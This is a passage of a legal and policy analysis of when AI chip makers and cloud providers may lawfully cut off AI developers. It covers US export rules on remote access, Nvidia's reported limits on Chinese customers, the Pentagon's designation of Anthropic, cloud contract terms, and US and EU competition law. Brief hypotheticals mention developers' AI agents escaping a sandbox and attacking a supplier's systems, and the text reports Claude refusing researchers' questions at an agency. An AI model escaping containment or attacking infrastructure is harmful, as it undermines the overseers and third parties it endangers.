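Another part of the rule requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips, whoever will use them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight adds that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

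The rule leaves one large gap. It does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not left the country.

### From Nvidia to the neoclouds

Nvidia reportedly began limiting Chinese renters before the rule appeared. On November 3 the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers worldwide to sell no more than 49% of their services to Chinese customers. The report relied on five unnamed people, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Sales staff reportedly gave the instruction verbally, for new contracts only. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* dates the instruction to the summer and describes the limit as a share of revenue, which could differ from a share of services.

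The cap closely matches a limit that BIS announced two weeks later. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS said that a 2023 control already required a licence if a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre, using more than 50% of its computing. Nvidia may have been guarding against that interpretation, but it has not explained its reasons.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describes two other measures. Nvidia more than halved the number of Asian companies that could buy its chips, and it required tracking software from Southeast Asian providers that wanted to become official partners. Nvidia was under political pressure, partly because the US government was investigating one of its cloud customers over alleged smuggling.

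After BIS released the rule, the effects spread down the supply chain within about ten days:

1. Nvidia told server makers, including Dell and Supermicro, to stop shipping to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, a republished *Financial Times* story, attributes this to three unnamed people. Nvidia declined to comment, and the halt may be temporary.
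2. Companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds to serve no Chinese companies at all if they wanted to keep buying. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, relays this from CNBC and names nobody who received the warning.
3. Some bankers stopped lending to Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that planned to rent computing to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. About $500 million of credit was at stake, according to two of the *Financial Times*' unnamed sources.
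4. Asian data centres tried to sell capacity meant for Chinese customers to American buyers. This comes from a named source, Ronit Jain, in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Jain's company is building an exchange for computing capacity, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

Suppliers will evidently turn away valuable customers when a government makes it dangerous to serve them. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, though that included some sales in Taiwan and China.

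### Testing for over-compliance

Over-compliance means refusing more customers than the law requires, to avoid legal or political risk. It is easy to allege whenever a company reacts strongly to a new rule, so each refusal has to be compared with what the law required.

The halt in shipments was probably mostly ordinary compliance. Since November 19 the law has required a licence to supply almost any buyer in those four countries, unless the buyer has a US parent, and suppliers could not get licences immediately. A cloud executive complained to the *Financial Times* that nobody knew how to apply. Nvidia would have gone further than the law required if it also held back servers meant for American-owned data centres, but it is not clear that it did.

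The demand that neoclouds serve no Chinese companies went further than the law. The table compares the demand, the rule and Nvidia's reported cap for three hypothetical data centres that have only H100s. All three are outside the United States and outside the countries to which every shipment needs a licence.

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented to Chinese companies | TPP rented to them | What the law requires | Nvidia's reported cap | Sellers' reported demand |
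|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 (60%) | 9.5 million | A licence, if BIS is right about the 2023 control | Refuse | Refuse |
| 2,000 | 500 (25%) | 7.9 million | No licence | Serve | Refuse |
| 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 158 million | A licence | Serve | Refuse |

The 2,000-chip data centre is a case of over-compliance, because it could lawfully keep its Chinese customers but would lose its chip supply if it did. Nvidia's 49% cap could not satisfy the new rule, because a big provider, such as the largest data centre, can stay far below the cap and still rent out more than ten times the rule's threshold.

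The sellers' caution is understandable. Suppose the 2,000-chip data centre shares computing work with another site that rents 300 H100s to Chinese companies. Together, the two sites rent 800 chips to Chinese companies, or about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. A seller who did not know about the second site could break the law. A ban on all Chinese customers makes the calculation unnecessary. It also costs the seller little while other buyers are waiting for the chips, but the neocloud loses the customer.

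The evidence for over-compliance is therefore fairly good, but most of it comes from unnamed people and covers only a few weeks. The sellers might relax once BIS explains how to get a licence. The bankers' reaction is harder to classify as over-compliance. The rule puts its licensing duties on those who supply or hold the chips, so it did not forbid the loan, but a lender has good reason to avoid a data centre that may never receive its servers.

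A law against supplying irresponsible AI developers could produce the same behaviour. If the law presumed that a supplier knew about any misconduct its customer failed to disprove, suppliers would probably drop small developers that could not afford the paperwork. Suppliers would have much more reason to investigate and keep a customer as valuable as OpenAI.

Over-compliance can also deprive the government of information. Tan notes that US intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, so Chinese customers on those clouds may reveal something about their AI work. A government that cuts off access to a network, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, loses some of its ability to gather information through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

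### Whether BIS had the authority

BIS may have gone beyond what Congress authorised. It used to advise that export rules did not cover a company renting out computing power, because the company was not sending the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale quotes that advice and notes that BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The bill would redefine exports to include remote access, which Tan says would let BIS regulate rentals from data centres in the United States too. The House of Representatives has passed it but the Senate has not, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

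The government seems to have been divided. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule.

BIS has a good legal argument about new shipments. Sending a chip abroad is clearly an export, and Tan, writing six months before the rule, thought BIS could already set conditions on who would use the chip remotely. BIS's argument is weaker for chips already abroad, because the rule treats a change to a forbidden use as a "transfer" even if the chip stays in the same rack under the same owner.

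The claim about past deals is the hardest to defend. BIS says that the 2023 control always covered data centres used mainly by Chinese companies, and it advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. Some of those companies may have relied on BIS's earlier advice that renting out computing was not an export. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about these deals "contestable".

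A court could strike down part of the rule, but suppliers will probably obey it in the meantime. Companies that need licences from BIS have an obvious reason not to sue it.

### Pressure without an order

Officials can also get a supplier to refuse without ordering it to, by hinting at what will happen if it doesn't. US free-speech law restricts this when the aim is to suppress speech. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited distributors to ask what they had done, and a distributor withdrew the books. The commission had no power to ban anything, but the Supreme Court held that it was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

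In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told the insurance market Lloyd's she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to drop it, but they may not coerce a private company into punishing the group's speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, courts consider the official's tone and power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

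A cloud provider could easily end up in Lloyd's position. If an official threatened the provider with an antitrust case unless it dropped an AI developer that had criticised the government, the developer would have a strong free-speech claim. The claim would be weaker if the official wanted the provider to stop a dangerous training run, because the official would be objecting to the developer's conduct rather than its opinions. Courts have not settled how much of AI development counts as speech.

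The developer would also have to prove that the official caused the refusal. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, another 2024 case, people who objected to the removal of social-media posts lost largely because the companies had their own reasons for removing them. A cloud provider with broad safety terms could nearly always point to such a reason.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government can use its influence over other companies against a developer it considers too cautious. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for all lawful uses. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

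In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Hegseth had claimed that contractors would have to stop using them throughout their business. Anthropic replied that he had no authority over work unrelated to defence contracts, according to ARY News' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026).

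The government argues that soldiers can't depend on a model that might refuse to work during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. There is also a reasonable democratic argument that elected officials, not a software company, should decide how the military lawfully uses what it buys.

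These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but weaker reasons to restrict what its contractors use. OpenAI, which reached its own classified agreement with the Pentagon, said it had the same red lines and wanted the government to withdraw the designation. If the red lines were the same, they alone can hardly explain the government's treatment of Anthropic, though the two contracts may have worded them differently. A trade group whose members include Nvidia and Amazon also objected to using a supply-chain designation in a procurement dispute.

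Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside the designation under a law about sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". She found that this law did not describe a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*.

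On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation two to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but rejected the company's constitutional claims. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

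Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, contractors can't use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

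Anthropic lost customers because of the designation but kept its supply of computing power, since Amazon and Google can still rent it chips. A broader order that barred military contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all would apply to both cloud providers, because they sell to the military.

The appeals court's reasoning could also apply to a supplier that tried to enforce safety standards. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the law may now cover American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's operational needs. A cloud provider that reserved the right to suspend a military customer's unsafe training run would impose such a restriction, and the Pentagon might designate it a supply-chain risk as well.

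## The law when one supplier refuses alone

When no government has ordered a refusal, a supplier needs a contractual right to refuse. A supplier with a large enough share of its market must also comply with competition law, which prohibits some refusals that the contract allows. Premise 5, that the refusal is lawful, is easier to satisfy in the United States than in the European Union.

### What a cloud contract allows

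AWS's standard customer agreement (AWS, 2026) allows AWS to end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. AWS can also suspend service immediately if it reasonably determines that the customer is in material breach, or that the customer's use poses a security risk to AWS or anyone else or could expose AWS to liability. After a suspension, AWS can terminate at once only if the problem cannot be fixed. Otherwise the customer has 30 days to fix it.

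These terms would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, even activity it did not authorise, so a developer could not easily blame its AI agents. The terms are much less useful against a developer that skips a safety test. AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) forbids, among other things, illegal activity, violating other people's rights, and encouraging violence or "other serious harm". A developer that trains a model without the tests it promised may have done none of these. AWS could argue that an untested model is a security risk to others, but it would need evidence, and it promises not to look at customers' content except to run its services or obey the law.

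A supplier that wants to enforce safety promises should therefore put them in the contract before anybody breaks them. AWS can change its standard terms by posting a new version, but a clause added in June would not turn a test skipped in May into a breach. The largest developers presumably negotiate their own contracts, which the supplier cannot change alone and may not be able to end on 30 days' notice. Once a contract includes a safety clause, the supplier may be able to check compliance without inspecting the customer's systems. AWS already requires customers to provide information it reasonably requests to verify that they are following the agreement, so under such a clause it could ask for test records.

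AWS's standard terms let a wrongly suspended customer recover very little. They exclude claims for lost profits and unavailable services, and cap AWS's total liability at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. A customer whose contract AWS terminates for cause also loses the 30 days that other departing customers get to retrieve their data, which for an AI developer could include its models. These limits protect a supplier that cuts off a customer by honest mistake, and may also protect one that does so to hurt a competitor.

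AWS can also terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", so an official who wanted AWS to drop a developer would not need a formal order. If the official threatened AWS in order to punish the developer for its speech, the developer could sue the official, as the National Rifle Association did in *Vullo*, but would struggle to show that AWS had broken the contract.

### Why Parler lost its request

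Parler's lawsuit against AWS in January 2021 depended heavily on two neighbouring clauses in their contract. One let either side terminate if the other left a material breach uncured for 30 days, and Parler argued that AWS owed it those 30 days. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington, in its *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), relied on the next clause, which let AWS terminate immediately whenever it had the right to suspend a customer. AWS could suspend a customer for any breach. Parler did not deny that posts on its network broke AWS's policy, and it acknowledged a backlog of 26,000 posts that potentially encouraged violence.

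Parler also claimed that AWS had conspired with Twitter to reduce competition, but had no evidence of an agreement. Twitter had signed a contract with AWS in December 2020, but AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service and so could not have suspended it for similar posts. The judge, Barbara Rothstein, also found that the public interest did not favour making AWS host violent content so soon after the attack on the Capitol. She ruled before either side had obtained evidence from the other, and she decided only whether AWS had to restore service while the case continued, not Parler's underlying claims.

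An AI developer might do better than Parler if it could plausibly deny the breach. AWS's current terms would also help the developer somewhat, because they require a *material* breach for suspension and usually allow 30 days before termination for cause. Under these terms, AWS could still have taken Parler offline just as quickly, but it would have had to wait longer to end the contract.

### The American freedom to refuse

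American companies may normally choose their customers. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Colgate* (1919), after a soap maker refused to supply dealers who sold below its suggested prices. The Court held that a seller could announce its conditions in advance and refuse to deal with anyone who ignored them, if it was not trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

That proviso left room for an exception, which the Court applied in *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski areas in Aspen, Colorado, and had for years offered a joint pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The company ended the joint pass, refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, and would not accept vouchers it could have redeemed at full value. The Court upheld a verdict against the company because the jury could have concluded that it gave up immediate profit to harm a smaller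 competitor.

The Court limited this exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), placing *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. A statute required Verizon to share its telephone network with competitors, and a customer of one competitor complained that it had shared poorly. The Court rejected the monopoly claim. It reasoned that Verizon had never voluntarily shared its network in this way, so its reluctance revealed little about its motives. The justices also worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and leave judges to set prices and terms.

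Slawson, in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, sets out the test that a federal court later drew from these cases when the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook. A monopolist's refusal to deal with a competitor is illegal only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The monopolist previously dealt with the competitor voluntarily, and presumably at a profit.
2. It still sells the same product to similar customers.
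3. It gave up short-term profit to harm competition, and not for a valid business purpose.

The court interpreted the last condition to require that a predatory motive be the only conceivable explanation for the refusal. Slawson therefore expects lawsuits against suppliers of computing power to be very hard to win. Developers would have an easy case if a dominant cloud provider had spare capacity but stopped serving all of them except its own partner. They would have almost no case if the provider moved the capacity to its own models and those models improved substantially. Even if the models hardly improved, the provider could claim that it had hoped they would.

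A refusal on safety grounds could look suspicious under this test if it leaves chips idle, because the supplier then gives up profit, as the ski company did. The supplier would have to explain the loss, and could cite ordinary business purposes such as avoiding liability, protecting its reputation or keeping its systems secure. A general wish to protect the public might be harder to defend, because antitrust courts mainly consider effects on competition. But while chips are scarce, a supplier that rents them to somebody else gives up little or no profit, so the shortage also makes a refusal legally safer.

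### Dominant suppliers in Europe

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. Under guidelines the European Commission adopted in September 2026, a company with less than 40% of a market is generally unlikely to be dominant (Crowell & Moring, *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies*, 2026). Individual cloud providers may fall below this level, since Slawson puts Amazon's share of the cloud market in 2023 at 32%, Microsoft's at 23% and Google's at 10%. However, the Commission could define a narrower market, such as very large clusters of AI chips. Nvidia would find it harder to deny dominance. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* considers dominance likely at several stages of the AI supply chain.

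A dominant company that refuses access to something it built for its own use has a strong defence under *Bronner* (1998). In that case, an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that such a refusal is abusive only if access is indispensable, the refusal would eliminate all competition from the company that asked, and the refusal has no objective justification. The claim normally fails if that company has a substitute, even a less advantageous one. If *Bronner* governed sales of AI chips, a developer that could rent Google's TPUs at a higher price would probably lose a case against Nvidia.

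The Court narrowed this defence in its Android Auto judgment of February 2025. The energy company Enel wanted Google to make Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen, work with JuicePass, its app for finding charging stations. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) holds that access need not be indispensable if the dominant company developed its platform for other companies to use. It can be enough that the platform would make the app more attractive, even if the app's maker has continued to grow without it. Google could refuse if access would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to develop the necessary software within a reasonable time, in return for appropriate payment.

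Van Bael & Bellis (2025), a law firm, says the judgment means that *Bronner*'s strict conditions no longer apply to "open" digital platforms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) extend the principle to any input that a dominant company developed for outsiders to use. Nvidia designs chips to sell and cloud providers build data centres to rent out, so on the Commission's view *Bronner* would probably protect neither. However, the guidelines do not bind the courts, and Freshfields, another law firm, argues that they emphasise the case law that helps the Commission intervene.

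The Commission also lists a more familiar abuse, in which a dominant company disrupts supplies to an existing customer that competes with it. The customer is protected if it follows regular commercial practices and its orders are not out of the ordinary. A developer that has rented chips for years and asks for its usual number would probably qualify, unless it had broken the contract.

A dominant company can justify a refusal on safety grounds, but it has to prove the justification. The Commission accepts public-interest objectives such as public health and product safety if they are genuine and objectively defined, for example by legislation or an impartial standards process. But it says dominant companies should not take it upon themselves to make other companies obey the law or to eliminate products they regard as dangerous, even if they are right about the danger. This comes close to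 rejecting supplier enforcement by dominant companies. They may still protect the security of their own services, but a refusal must be proportionate, so a complete cut-off is hard to justify if a cap on computing would have achieved the same aim.

### A refusal by Nvidia

Suppose Nvidia stopped selling to a developer it considered reckless. Nvidia accounts for 65.5% of the AI chips shipped by the five largest suppliers, and its share of chips sold on the open market must be higher, because Google and Amazon put many of their chips in their own data centres. An American court could well find that Nvidia has monopoly power, but having that power is not illegal in itself.

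Nvidia has built AI models, so it may compete with the developer. If it does not, *Aspen Skiing* hardly applies, since Nvidia would not be excluding a competitor. A competing developer that had never bought from Nvidia would still have no claim under the Facebook test. A long-standing customer might have one, but Nvidia could probably defeat it with records showing that it refused because of a genuine safety concern. In the United States, then, a refusal is riskier for Nvidia when it competes with the developer, but it is probably still lawful.

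Whether Nvidia competes with the customer matters more in Europe. Refusing to supply a competitor could harm competition directly, so Nvidia would have to show that its safety standard was objective and that a milder measure would not have worked. If Nvidia had no competing model, it would face less legal risk, but still some. In *United Brands* (1978), the Court of Justice ruled against a dominant banana supplier that had cut off a Danish distributor for helping to advertise another company's bananas. The distributor was mainly a customer, but the Court did not want a dominant supplier to discipline customers for dealing with its competitors. A real safety concern would be a much better reason, but Nvidia would still need to prove it. Its motive would also be harder to trust if it owned shares in a competitor of the developer it refused to supply.

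Slawson wants the United States to regulate suppliers of computing power more strictly by requiring "compute neutrality". A supplier would have to sell in the interest of its computing business, whatever the effect on its own AI models. Such a law would prevent a cloud provider from using safety as a pretext to deny computing power to a competitor. Unless it made an exception for genuine safety concerns, it would also prevent most of the refusals that supplier enforcement depends on.

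### Nvidia's AI Compute Partnership

Through its AI Compute Partnership, Nvidia promised to rent small cloud providers' unused chips in return for a share of their revenue. Nvidia named Sharon AI and Firmus Technologies as the first providers to join. Under the proposed deals, Nvidia and the provider would agree an hourly rate per chip that covered the provider's costs, and Nvidia would take half of any revenue above that rate, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint. If the agreed rate were $2 an hour and the provider charged $3, Nvidia would get 50 cents an hour.

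Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* reports that Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told investors the company would be paid twice, once for the hardware and again through rent. Nvidia's $36 billion of commitments typically last six years and shrink as providers find other customers.

Nvidia had told some providers to rent only to customers it approved. In late August, the *Journal* reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals, and that employees worried about antitrust law had told current and potential customers there were sensitivities about how far Nvidia could dictate how its customers did business. Nvidia denied the pause, and its spokeswoman said the business model was "still in place" and continued to evolve. As Tom's Hardware points out, the *Journal* had not claimed that Nvidia had abandoned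 the programme, so the spokeswoman's statement does not settle whether Nvidia paused individual deals.

The customer-approval requirement may have had an innocent purpose. Nvidia would have to cover any shortfall in rental income, so it had a financial interest in who rented the chips. But the requirement would also have given Nvidia influence over AI developers that were not its direct customers, including competitors of companies it had invested in.

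A chip maker could impose a similar requirement for safety reasons in two ways. It could announce that it would not sell to providers that served unsafe developers, and then decide alone whom to supply. *Colgate* would give this approach some protection. Or it could require providers to promise to serve only approved developers. That promise would be an agreement, and US courts would weigh its effects on competition under a different part of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute. The promise would give the chip maker firmer control over who used its chips but expose it to more legal risk.

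### When China requires supply

Nvidia also has a duty to supply customers in China because of its $6.9 billion purchase in 2020 of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres. The OECD reports that China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, approved the purchase with conditions after a year-long review. The conditions required Nvidia to supply customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and keep its products compatible with those of other companies.

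US export controls later stopped Nvidia from supplying some of the products Chinese customers wanted. In September 2025 the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the country's antimonopoly law and the conditions on the purchase, and said it would investigate further. It did not explain what Nvidia had done wrong, so the finding may not concern the export controls.

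If it does concern them, Nvidia can at least reply that American law left it no choice. It could not say that if it refused a Chinese developer on its own judgement about safety. A policy that applied the same published test to American and Chinese developers would be easier to reconcile with the duty not to discriminate. But the Chinese regulator might still conclude that Nvidia's promise to supply customers did not entitle it to supervise them.

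### A failed audit under both laws

Suppose a cloud provider sells its own AI models and has rented computing to a competing developer for three years. Their contract requires both the developer and the provider's AI division to pass an independent safety audit every year. The auditor finds that the developer's agents can escape their sandbox. The developer does not fix the problem by the contract's deadline, and the provider ends all service.

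The provider appears to have followed its contract. Whether it has broken competition law depends on further facts, which differ from case to case in the table.

| Facts | Likely result in the United States | Likely result in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| The provider has 30% of the market | The provider wins | The provider probably wins |
| It has 80%, and its own models passed the same audit | The provider probably wins | Uncertain |
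| It has 80%, and its own models failed the same audit but kept running | Uncertain | The developer probably wins |
| It has 80%, and it relied on its own opinion without an audit | The provider probably wins on monopoly law but may have broken the contract | The developer probably wins |
| It has 80%, and the developer's agents were attacking its systems | The provider wins | The provider probably wins if it acted proportionately |

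Market share is the first consideration in both systems. A provider with 30% of the market could normally drop the developer even for a poor reason, as long as the contract allowed it. For a provider with 80%, the most damaging fact would be that it excused its own models from the test it applied to a competitor, because that would make safety look like a pretext.

Even then, an American court would ask what the provider did with the capacity. Suppose the developer had been paying $100 million a month, of which $60 million was the provider's profit. If the provider rented the same chips to others at the same price, it sacrificed nothing, and the developer would probably lose. If it left the chips idle, it gave up $60 million a month, and the developer could argue that only a plan to remove a competitor explained the loss. If it gave the chips to its own AI division, the case would depend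 largely on whether the division's models could plausibly benefit from them.

In Europe, it would matter more who wrote the audit standard. The provider would have a much better defence if the test came from a recognised standards body than from its own staff. The Commission is particularly suspicious of a dominant company that sets rules for its own competitors. If the rules lack objective criteria and detailed procedures, and let the company exclude competitors at its discretion, the Commission regards them as harmful by their very nature. It developed this principle from a 2023 judgment about football's governing bodies, which organised competitions and also decided whether anyone else could. A cloud provider that writes a safety test for developers it competes with would be in a similar position.

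The provider would also need evidence from before the dispute. An EU court doubted the drug company AstraZeneca's justification for its conduct partly because no internal document supported it. The provider should therefore have recorded why it chose the test, how it treated other customers that failed, and why it ended all service when it could have stopped only the developer's training runs. Ending all service could lose it the case in Europe even if it had done everything else properly.

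A developer with a good case might still not survive long enough to win it. Monopoly cases can take years, and Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, argue that late enforcement will not restore lost competition. The developer would need a court to order the supplier to restore its computing access within days or weeks. In the United States, it would usually have to show that it was likely to win the case before a court would grant that order. Parler failed to show this, although it claimed that AWS's suspension threatened it with extinction.

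## The law when suppliers refuse together

A developer that rents computing from several clouds can keep working if any one of them refuses to supply it. In the slow case, the hypothetical developer with 1,400 megawatts would lose 5.4 months' work if its largest supplier refused, but 12 months' work if all three did, because it would have no computing until it found new suppliers. The loss from a joint refusal would probably be more than 12 months, because the developer would have to replace twice as much capacity as if only its largest supplier had refused.

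A concerted refusal, meaning an agreement among companies not to deal with someone, would also ease the incentive problem. In the game with two suppliers, one that refuses alone doubles its competitor's profit. An agreement to refuse prevents this if both suppliers keep it. But each could take the whole sale by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need to monitor one another and punish cheating. US courts have been hostile to such private policing since at least 1941. Premise 5, that the refusal is lawful, is therefore much weaker for a concerted refusal than for a unilateral one.

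### When US law condemns a boycott outright

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main standards courts apply. Under the per se rule, a court presumes that certain agreements, such as price fixing, harm competition, and will not consider the companies' reasons for making them. Under the rule of reason, which governs most cases, the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm, and the companies can then offer a justification. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

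The Supreme Court used to condemn most group boycotts outright. In *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), makers of women's dresses wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying their designs and agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. The Guild sent inspectors into shops and ran tribunals, with a right of appeal, to decide whether a dress was a copy. It also audited its members' books and fined those who sold to blacklisted shops. Its members sold more than 60% of the dresses that wholesaled at $10.75 or more.

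The Court upheld an order ending the scheme. It called the Guild an "extra-governmental agency" that made its own rules and punished people for breaking them. The Guild's members said they were preventing a wrong, but the Court replied that they could not organise a boycott even if every state had made copying unlawful. So a group of cloud providers could not defend a boycott merely by proving that the developer had broken the law. The Guild had tribunals and still lost, which suggests that a fair hearing would not be enough either.

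*Radiant Burners* (1961) is the closest of these cases to a refusal by cloud providers. A manufacturer twice submitted a gas heater to the American Gas Association's laboratory, which declined to approve it. Gas utilities then refused to supply gas for use in the heater. The manufacturer alleged that its heater was safer than approved models, that the tests were not objective, and that competing manufacturers in the association had influenced them. Lower courts dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding that the manufacturer did not need to show that the refusal had harmed the general public. The justices did not decide whether the allegations were true, so the case leaves open whether utilities may agree to refuse a heater that has failed a fair test.

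The Court later narrowed the per se rule. *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) involved a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops that expelled one member without notice, an explanation or a hearing. The Court held that the expulsion was automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. It said the boycotts that courts usually condemn outright are meant to disadvantage competitors by cutting off supplies or customers they need. The companies behind them often dominate the market and have no plausible argument that the boycott makes it more efficient.

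A boycott that escapes the per se rule can still be illegal. In *Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who used them to check whether treatment was necessary. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason but found against the dentists without requiring a detailed study of the market, because the dentists had plainly denied insurers something the insurers wanted. The dentists argued that insurers' reliance on X-rays could lead to poor care and might violate state law. The Court found no adequate evidence of harm to patients, and said that competitors may not collude to stop a practice merely because it is illegal.

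### Why safety is a weak defence

A sincere safety concern gives suppliers limited protection under antitrust law, because courts mainly consider the effect on competition. In *Professional Engineers* (1978), a society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price before a client had chosen one of them. It argued that price competition would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that defendants cannot argue under the rule of reason that competition itself is unreasonable, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

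The ruling is a serious obstacle for any supplier whose real argument is that competition makes AI developers reckless. An unnamed expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argues that the ruling may prevent courts from offsetting harm to competition with safety benefits at all. The Supreme Court took a similar position in 2021, when it said that colleges wanting special treatment for their limits on athletes' benefits should ask Congress.

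Suppliers could reply that the engineers' clients were at least able to compare reputations and decide how much to pay for a careful design, whereas the victims of a cyberattack by AI agents may never have dealt with the developer. Competition for customers gives the developer little reason to protect them. This may be a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it is a risky argument to rely on in court, because a badly designed bridge can also kill people who did not choose the engineer, and the Court still rejected the defence.

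Suppliers would do better to claim benefits that antitrust law recognises. An audit, for example, could help buyers choose between developers. A refusal could protect the supplier's own data centres from a customer's AI agents, making its service more reliable for other customers. These arguments would cover only part of what a safety campaigner wants, since a developer's carelessness may not threaten its supplier's systems.

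### The European rule on agreements

Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object or effect. Collective boycotts usually count as restrictions by object, which are harmful enough by nature that the authorities need not prove their effects. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

EU law differs from the per se rule in allowing companies to justify any agreement, at least in theory. Under Article 101(3), they have to prove four things:

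1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
4. The agreement does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

The indispensability condition would be the hardest for a group of cloud providers to meet, because they would have to explain why publishing the audit result was not enough.

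A Dutch dispute about crane safety shows how the EU courts treat private certification. A foundation that certified crane-hire firms banned them from hiring extra cranes from uncertified firms. In 1997 the EU's lower court upheld the European Commission's finding that the ban was illegal. The quality of the foundation's certification could not justify the ban, because the system was not properly open to outsiders and did not accept equivalent guarantees from other systems.

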